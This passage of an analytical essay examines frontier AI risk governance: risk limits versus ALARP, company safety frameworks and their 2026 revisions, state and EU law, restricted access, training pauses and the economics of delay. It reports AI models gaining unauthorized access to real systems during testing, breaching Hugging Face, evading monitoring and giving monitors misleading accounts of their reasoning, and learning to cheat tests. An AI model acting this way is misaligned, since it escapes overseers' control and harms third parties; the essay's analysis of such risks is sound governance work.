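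The strictness of the disaster limit depends on how one extends it beyond 50 deaths. One common method lowers the permitted frequency in proportion to the death toll. An attack that kills 100,000 people is 2,000 times as deadly as an accident that kills 50, so its permitted frequency would be 1 in 10 million a year. Another method gives extra weight to large disasters by dividing the permitted frequency for 50 deaths by the square of 2,000, which gives 1 in 20 billion a year.

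Even the milder method can be stricter than ALARP. In the first section's example, a developer could release a model under ALARP that added a one-in-a-million chance of such an attack. If that chance recurs every year, it is ten times the proportional limit, and the developer may not release the model, however much withholding it would cost.

### What a limit can do, and where the weighing goes

A fixed limit works even for an infinitely bad harm such as human extinction, unlike a justification test or an ALARP duty that covers withholding a model. For example, a government could require a model's yearly chance of causing extinction to stay below 1 in 10 million without putting a monetary value on extinction.

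A limit also makes it harder for a company to rationalize a release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists this among the main arguments for limits, along with making sure that someone acts on the results of a risk assessment. A company that has just spent billions on training a model has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable, which is harder to do if it has to meet a limit published two years earlier.

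Choosing the figure still requires this weighing, though. The same paper argues that whoever sets a limit must decide how to trade harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both.

A limit can look absolute to employers but rest on an earlier judgement about cost and what industry can manage. HSE's old maximum exposure limits for hazardous substances worked this way. HSE set each limit at the level that was reasonably practicable in the job where exposure was hardest to control, and employers then had to treat anything above it as intolerable.

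HSE also considers cost when it advises on housing near chemical plants. It advises against most significant new developments if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. It can be this strict because refusing new housing costs relatively little. By the same reasoning, a government might set a lower risk limit for a model that has not yet been trained than for one that hospitals already rely on.

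### What the companies have promised

Developers seldom set a limit on risk itself. Their frameworks name dangerous capabilities and require safeguards once a model has one, so a developer halts only if the safeguards aren't ready. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic listed as current on 2 December 2026, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

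| Company | What triggers a halt | What stops | What lets the company proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that can automate AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards | Development and deployment, as needed | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loss of the lead; in the second case, matching competitors' safeguards |
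| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" capability without sufficient safeguards | Release at High; further development as well at Critical | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" without an adequate safety case | Release, and large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research | Approval of the safety case by an internal governance body |

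In each case the company judges for itself whether it has met the condition for going ahead.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, dealt with training more directly but still gave the company an alternative to stopping. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would either put further development or deployment on hold or take other steps, such as more precise testing.

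### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic once came closest to a true limit. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". That summary of the commitment includes no exception for competition.

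Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February 2026 that dropped the unilateral commitment. The company says the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if one stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the careless ones would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an interview in which an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

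This is a serious objection to a limit that binds one company. Suppose three developers each add a 1 in 3,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and the most careful one stops. The total falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500, and it could rise if customers move to the other two. But the objection is much weaker against a legal limit that binds all three. Anthropic itself suggests that the best way to carry out its safety recommendations for the industry would be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. It also admits that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and others race ahead, had not yet arisen when it gave up the pledge.

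Anthropic lost some trust over the change. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding the company to a mast. A pledge is a weak limit if the company can revise it when it becomes burdensome, even if the revision is sensible.

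The remaining commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. They would not cover a model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon unless it also met that definition. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections for such a model and expects them to be good enough, but declines to guarantee it. A later revision added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

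Anthropic used this kind of discretion in November 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition depends on a judgement about progress and doesn't specify a level of risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

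The policy has also moved towards the other positions. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which amounts to a justification test. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the reports. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already create, the board and an outside trust must approve too. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay a model until it has. This is close to how a duty-holder follows good practice.

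### OpenAI at its highest threshold

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set something like a fixed limit on risk. The company scored a model's risk after safeguards, and could release it only at "medium" or below and continue developing it only at "high" or below. Under the 2025 version, the test is whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for a Critical capability. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

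On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and let the rest continue.

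OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. More than one concern led to these delays, as another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

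On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, it released the model with stronger protections, as it explained in *Safety overview* (2026).

The framework made OpenAI stop some expensive work, which counts in favour of thresholds. But crossing the highest threshold led to new safeguards and a short delay, and OpenAI decided when the safeguards were good enough. If they greatly reduced the danger, release was consistent with a limit on risk. The threshold can't be used to tell whether they did, because it describes what the model can do, not how likely it is to harm anyone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework by 18 August.

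### Europe, California and New York

Governments have begun to build on these documents. Providers can show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risks by signing a Code of Practice. The Code's rule on proceeding comes closest to a legal limit. A signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must take measures before proceeding, such as adding safeguards and reassessing the model. Where necessary, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it.

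This covers training as well as release, so it is broader than most company frameworks. The Code requires each signatory to have a limit and respect it, but the signatory proposes where the limit should lie and writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, largely in terms of capabilities.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the maximum fine for a developer that breaks its own framework is $1 million per violation, and that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a developer stood to lose £500 million by withholding a model, a single fine would be well under 1% of that loss. A developer may also revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic deals with the California law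 in a separate compliance document, so the state cannot necessarily enforce the promises in Anthropic's main policy.

New York came closer to a prohibition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. Even the original wording did not set a purely fixed limit, because a court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would probably have considered the model's benefits and the cost of further precautions.

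### How the frameworks score

These laws rely on what companies write, so the quality of the writing matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on each criterion, with reasons and supporting quotations. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

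Companies scored lowest on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which a fixed limit requires. None reached 25%, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. One framework, mentioned in the second section, scored only 10% for its commitment to pause development. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and often left it unclear who could veto a decision.

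The researchers graded written commitments, not conduct, so low scores don't prove that the companies behave badly. The grades also involve judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors. The top score is out of date because Anthropic rewrote its policy about two months later.

### Limits without measurements

A limit of 1 in 10,000 is useful only if someone can tell a risk of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 50,000. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of valves and pumps. Frontier developers have no such data, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no stable scientific consensus that could replace it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls current estimates highly unreliable. It therefore recommends using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds when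 deciding whether to train or release a model.

An invented example shows how a limit on risk can become a rule about capabilities. A government caps the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from one model at 1 in 10,000. Analysts think that 20 groups a year would try to cause one, and that a model with a certain capability would give each group a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the yearly risk is about 1 in 50, so safeguards must cut that risk by 99.5% to meet the cap. Developers must then have safeguards at least that effective for any model with the capability, and they can test for the capability without estimating the risk again each time.

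The number of groups is the least reliable part of the calculation. If 200 would try instead of 20, a model that complies with the rule carries ten times the permitted risk, and no test of the model will reveal it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends that limits inform decisions but not determine them. That is prudent, but it gives up most of the benefit of a fixed limit, because a company that treats the limit as one consideration among several is back to weighing them against each other.

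When estimates are this poor, who bears the burden of proof can matter more than where the limit is set. Suppose the true risk could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The developer can't release the model if it has to prove that the risk is below the limit, but it can if the regulator has to prove that the risk is above it. OpenAI put the burden on proving safety when it acted on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical capability. A legal limit would have to do something similar, or it would restrict developers least when the risks are least understood. The developer's estimates would also need independent checks, since a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

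It is also hard to decide whether the limit should apply to each model or to all models together. Ten models that each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Limiting only the risk that each model adds to the existing level can be worse. If each new model may raise the existing risk by a tenth, ten successive releases multiply it by about 2.6, even if every developer obeys the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively in this way. A cap on total risk would prevent this, but a government would then have to divide the permitted risk among developers, which it could hardly do without judging whose models were worth more.

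### Below the line

A model that meets the limit can still be dangerous. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and a model's risk is 1 in 20,000, then under a limit alone the developer would not have to do anything more, even if a cheap filter would halve the risk. HSE avoids this problem by applying ALARP below the limit too, and it expects duty-holders to reduce risk to near the bottom of the tolerable region or below it.

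A government that copied the whole scheme would therefore need ALARP as well as a limit. Some of the measures for reducing risk further below the limit would be familiar ones whose burden can be measured, such as the monitoring that OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Others would be to delay the model's release by another month, offer it to fewer users or not release it at all. A developer couldn't use the limit to decide whether those count as reasonably practicable, because the model already meets it.

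## What is avoided by not training, not releasing or restricting access

A developer deciding how far to hold a model back has five main options: forgo training, delay it, use the finished model only inside the company, offer it to selected users, or release it to everyone with safeguards. The options remove different risks, so an ALARP assessment has to weigh each one separately.

Five risks matter most. Outsiders may misuse the model. Thieves may copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it without safeguards. The model may do damage while the company is training or testing it. The company may lose control of a model that its own staff use. Whoever controls a very capable model may gain too much power over everyone else.

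In the table, full release means that anyone can use the model through the company's servers, not that anyone can download it.

| Option | Misuse by outsiders | Theft of the weights | Harm during training and testing | Loss of control inside the company | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not training | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed for this model |
| Delaying training | Postponed; lower later if filters improve | Postponed; lower later if security improves | Postponed; lower later if test environments improve | Postponed; lower later if control methods improve | Postponed |
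| Internal use only | Mostly removed | Remains | Remains | Remains | Highest |
| Restricted access | Reduced | Remains | Remains | Remains | High |
| Full release with safeguards | Remains where safeguards fail | Remains | Remains | Remains | Lower, but the company still controls access |

### What remains once the model exists

Keeping a finished model private prevents most misuse by outsiders but does little about the other four risks. Harm during testing is the clearest example. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5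 took unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the testers had let it use. None of these incidents depended on a public release, and a developer has already run much of the risk of testing a model by the time it decides whether to release it.

Withholding a model doesn't protect its weights either, because a thief would steal them from the company's computers. Restricted access may even give thieves more places to attack. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud service would offer an Anthropic model to an approved list of organizations, so Amazon presumably also had systems to protect.

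Loss of control can begin inside the company if staff give a private model access to valuable code or ask it to help build its successor. Releasing the model extends the problem to customers' systems. OpenAI released Astra although it was better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

Concentration of power is the one risk that withholding a model makes worse, since only the company can then use it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that wide access to very capable AI would guard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta has a commercial interest in wide access, but the argument doesn't depend on that. For example, a company with sole use of the best model for finding software flaws would have an advantage over anyone whose software has them.

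Not training a model avoids this for that model, though someone else may build a similar one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known early case of withholding is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, nine months after the announcement.

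In its six-month review, OpenAI said four outside research organizations were already analysing the full model while it was still withheld from the public. Cornell University was studying whether people would believe the model's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon was looking for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how to detect the model's output.

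Their work informed OpenAI's final decision to release the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI reported that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. It cited the small size of the last increase as a reason for the release. The Middlebury team had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

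Withholding a model may remove less risk if a rival releases a similar one. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2.

A drawback of comparing each version with the previous one is that small increases can add up to a large one. The staged approach did give OpenAI time to look for misuse before it published the weights, a step it could not reverse because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

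### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could be used to attack other people's software. Its previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Axios reported that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands" and write the code to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the restricted programme on 7 April. The programme gave early access to organizations responsible for widely used software so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports more than 40 others. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries.

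In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". When it expanded the programme, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. The safeguards also had to be precise, because a defender and an attacker may make the same request.

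About two months after the April announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* describes as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Anthropic gave only selected groups access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer limits. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reported that the US government had barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them. Anthropic said the government apparently believed it knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

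The episode shows how easily a bypass could turn a full release with safeguards into one without them. It also shows that a company can withdraw a model it offers through its own servers, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 and, with the government's approval, restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations.

Anthropic kept the two versions separate in its next releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) says the two are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable 5.2, but organizations must apply for Mythos 5.2 and show that they do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. In April Anthropic had chosen the first users itself, and by October security teams could apply for one of three levels of access.

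For everyone else, the safeguards work partly by switching to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that this model usually answers the requests about cybersecurity or biology that the safeguards flag. A student with an innocent question may therefore still get an answer, while an attacker gets less help than the best model could give.

Users seem to lose little outside the restricted subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. Biologists could lose much more, and Anthropic had to revise Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests.

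Restricted access still depends on approved users keeping others out. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a news digest, links to a report that unauthorized people had used Mythos. Even an approved organization may have a dishonest employee or have a password stolen.

In April 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, too, planned to offer a model like Mythos only to a small set of companies, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. *5 ways AI models are getting too risky* also lists GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for biology and chemistry that only trusted users can access.

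### Pauses and delays in 2026

Besides restricting who could use Mythos, that autumn Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, postponed full internal use of one, and delayed training the next. News coverage sometimes confused these measures. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, explains that the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

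The release pause dealt with misuse by outsiders. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that spot dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Its own staff could still use the models while it improved the classifiers.

To address the risk of loss of control, Anthropic restricted how its staff could use one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. A company can therefore keep a model private and also restrict its use internally. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

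Delaying training from November to January at the earliest addressed risks that withholding the finished model would not have. The main purposes were to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

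The delay removed less risk than a complete halt would have. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, and kept selling its existing models. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety and security work. That could matter more than the six-week delay itself, because a delay makes the eventual model safer only if someone uses the time to improve it.

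Anthropic had already paused some training that summer, after the testing incidents. Nolan (2026) reported that the pause lasted several weeks, and that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose one, after OpenAI's two-week pause. The news site OODA Loop explains that Anthropic stopped the riskier training environments for unreleased models and later resumed most of them. Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests.

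According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria.

Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, so a company that paused testing but continued training would reduce one risk while understanding the others less well.

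### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have considered going much further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

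One option under debate, according to Mills's anonymous sources, is to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and use them only internally. Outsiders might still benefit through products for fields such as science and mathematics. Another option is to stop training new models entirely. Some insiders think researchers can solve the control problems, while others are not convinced. Mills doesn't report how many people support each option, but her account shows that staff see internal use and not training as separate choices.

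The reasons they give support not training the model. Training rewards a model for passing tests, which can teach it to cheat if cheating raises its score. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. If a model can deceive the people supervising it, keeping it inside the company leaves it with those same people, who may also give it more freedom than any customer would.

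In response, an Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point, telling Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also mentioned the delay to pretraining for security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The companies have reasons to keep using models they can't release. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Everyone can read the proof, so a company can withhold a model and still share some of what it produces. But an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

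### Which options can be weighed as safeguards

Treating all these options as a single measure, "holding the model back", can give the wrong answer. The example here again uses the invented model from the second section and scores each option by its benefits minus ten times its expected harm. The figures for restricted access and internal use are also invented.

| Option | Benefits | Expected harm | Score |
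|---|---|---|---|
| Full release with safeguards | £30 billion | £4 billion | −£10 billion |
| Restricted access | £18 billion | £1.6 billion | £2 billion |
| Internal use only | £3 billion | £1.4 billion | −£11 billion |
| Not training | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Restricted access is the best option here because the developer can choose its users. In the earlier example, offering the model to 1% of users cut benefits and harm equally. Here, limiting access to selected users, perhaps hospitals and network defenders, preserves 60% of the benefits while 40% of the harm remains. The developer could therefore keep the model, but would have to forgo it if full release were the only alternative.

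Internal use ranks last, below even full release, because it gives up 90% of the benefits and leaves 35% of the harm. Published discoveries could change this, but internal use would have to bring more than £14 billion of benefits to be better than not training. If D were 1, full release would be by far the best option.

Safeguards on a public model and restricted access can be weighed in the ordinary way. They limit who may use the model and for what, but the developer still trains and supplies it. A pause to fix a stated problem is also an ordinary safeguard, whether it suspends one training environment or delays the start of a training run.

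An assessment can also weigh keeping one finished model private, provided it counts only the risks this removes. Amodei makes a similar distinction between whether to build AI and how to build it, and treats a developer's willingness to hold a model back "when something looks wrong" as part of how to build it. He has an interest in that distinction because he heads a company that builds frontier models, but it fits the Lords' reasoning in Latimer.

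Not training a model is harder to treat as a safeguard. It removes the most risk, but weighing it means valuing everything the model might do before anyone has tested it. Even so, skipping one model in a series lets the business continue, whereas a proposal to stop training new models entirely is about whether to carry on the activity at all. A company that decided never to release another frontier model would no longer be in the business of supplying them to the public, but it could keep building them in private, and the risks of theft, testing and loss of control would continue.

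## Delaying a model or giving it up for good

Delaying a model is much easier to assess under ALARP than giving it up for good. The developer can still release the model later, so an analyst has to value only a few months' lost use and any customers the developer loses in the meantime. A delay also usually has a stated purpose, such as repairing a filter, and the developer can check afterwards whether the delay achieved it.

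### Six months in the worked example

The invented model from the second section would bring £30 billion of benefits and, after all other safeguards, do £4 billion of expected harm. With D at 10, the developer had to forgo it because the ratio of benefits to harm was only 7.5. Suppose six more months of safety work would halve the harm but lose £3 billion of benefits. The developer must delay, because the ratio of benefits lost to harm avoided is only 1.5. After the delay, the model would bring £27 billion of benefits and do £2 billion of expected harm. The ratio for forgoing it would then be 13.5, so the developer may release it.

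A developer that considers giving up a model before it considers a delay will abandon a model it could have released six months later. Scoring every option together avoids this mistake. On the earlier score of benefits minus ten times the harm, the delay gets £7 billion, more than the £2 billion for restricted access in the previous section. With D at 1, though, the delay isn't worth its cost, and the developer may release the model at once.

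If each further six months also cost £3 billion and halved the remaining harm, the results would be:

| Total delay | Harm removed by the last six months | Ratio | Must the developer wait? | Benefits and harm left if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | £2 billion | 1.5 | Yes | £27 billion and £2 billion |
| 12 months | £1 billion | 3 | Yes | £24 billion and £1 billion |
| 18 months | £0.5 billion | 6 | Yes | £21 billion and £0.5 billion |
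| 24 months | £0.25 billion | 12 | No | – |

The case for delay depends on it halving the harm. If six months of work produce no better safeguards, the developer has lost £3 billion and the harm is still £4 billion. The ratio of benefits to harm falls to 6.75, and the developer must forgo the model, which it could have done without waiting.

If a delay cut the harm by only a tenth, the developer would, oddly, have to delay the model and then give it up anyway. The delay would remove £400 million of harm at a cost of £3 billion, a ratio of 7.5. Giving the model up afterwards would remove the remaining £3.6 billion at a cost of £27 billion, which is also a ratio of 7.5. The developer could keep the model only if the delay cut the harm by almost a third, to below £2.7 billion. A developer therefore needs to forecast what the delay will achieve before it can say whether waiting is reasonably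 practicable.

### Waiting in order to learn

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the safeguards stay the same, provided the developer learns more about the danger. Economists call this the option value of waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in a 1974 paper on building on unspoilt land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Waiting keeps the option to build, while building now rules out restoring the land if it later proves more valuable untouched. If better information is coming, people who decide using only today's expected values will approve irreversible projects too often.

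Suppose the £4 billion of expected harm comes from a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 200,000 people, a loss of £400 billion at £2 million per death. Releasing the model now is worth £26 billion on average. Now suppose six months of testing would show for certain whether the disaster would happen, and the developer would cancel the model if so. There is a 99% chance that it will release a model worth £27 billion after testing, so waiting is worth £26.73 billion on average. That is £730 million better than releasing now, even with D at 1 and no improvement in the safeguards.

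Real tests are less reliable. With D at 1, waiting stops being worthwhile if the tests would miss a dangerous model more than about one time in five. With D at 10, waiting is better than either releasing the model or forgoing it if the tests would catch a dangerous model at least about a third of the time.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If the model would have helped doctors, some patients it could have saved will die during the six-month delay. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest if the harm is permanent, informative tests are coming, and the benefits will still be available afterwards.

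### Bostrom's surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats the deaths that occur during a delay as central to deciding when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His calculation counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that failure would kill everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching now beats never launching as long as

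(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk depends mostly on the assumed lifespan. If success added only 20 years, it would be 33%. Bostrom also counts a year lost the same as a year gained, which in effect sets D at 1. If lost years counted ten times as much, the highest acceptable risk would be about 77% under his lifespan assumption and about 5% if success added only 20 years.

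Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Let p be the chance of failure today, r the rate at which it falls, m the yearly risk of death now (1 in 40) and n the yearly risk after success (1 in 1,400). The best time to wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Waiting pays as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths that happen in the meantime. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum gives these results, among others:

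| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 1% | Launch | Launch | Launch | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when safety progress is moderately fast. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The results are also sensitive to how much people care about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with no safety progress and a 50% risk, the advice changes from launching at once to never launching.

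In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In ALARP terms, this is an argument for delaying release and against delaying training.

Bostrom also finds that a rule for responding to test results works better than a fixed launch date, as Arrow and Fisher's reasoning would suggest. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Even 20.6% is about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, and a launch at that risk would not be allowed under a fixed limit like HSE's.

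Critics on the forum mostly objected to counting only people now alive. One said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another said that life-years leave out much of what people want, including for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard this view as the whole truth and was examining one part of a larger moral question. He had argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best if future generations count too. The paper is therefore good evidence that delay does serious harm, but its recommended dates depend on a moral premise that he does not fully accept.

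### Proposals for a halt and what would end each

The best-known call for a temporary halt is an open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on them to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from the US senator Bernie Sanders. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused, but the leading developers carried on training.

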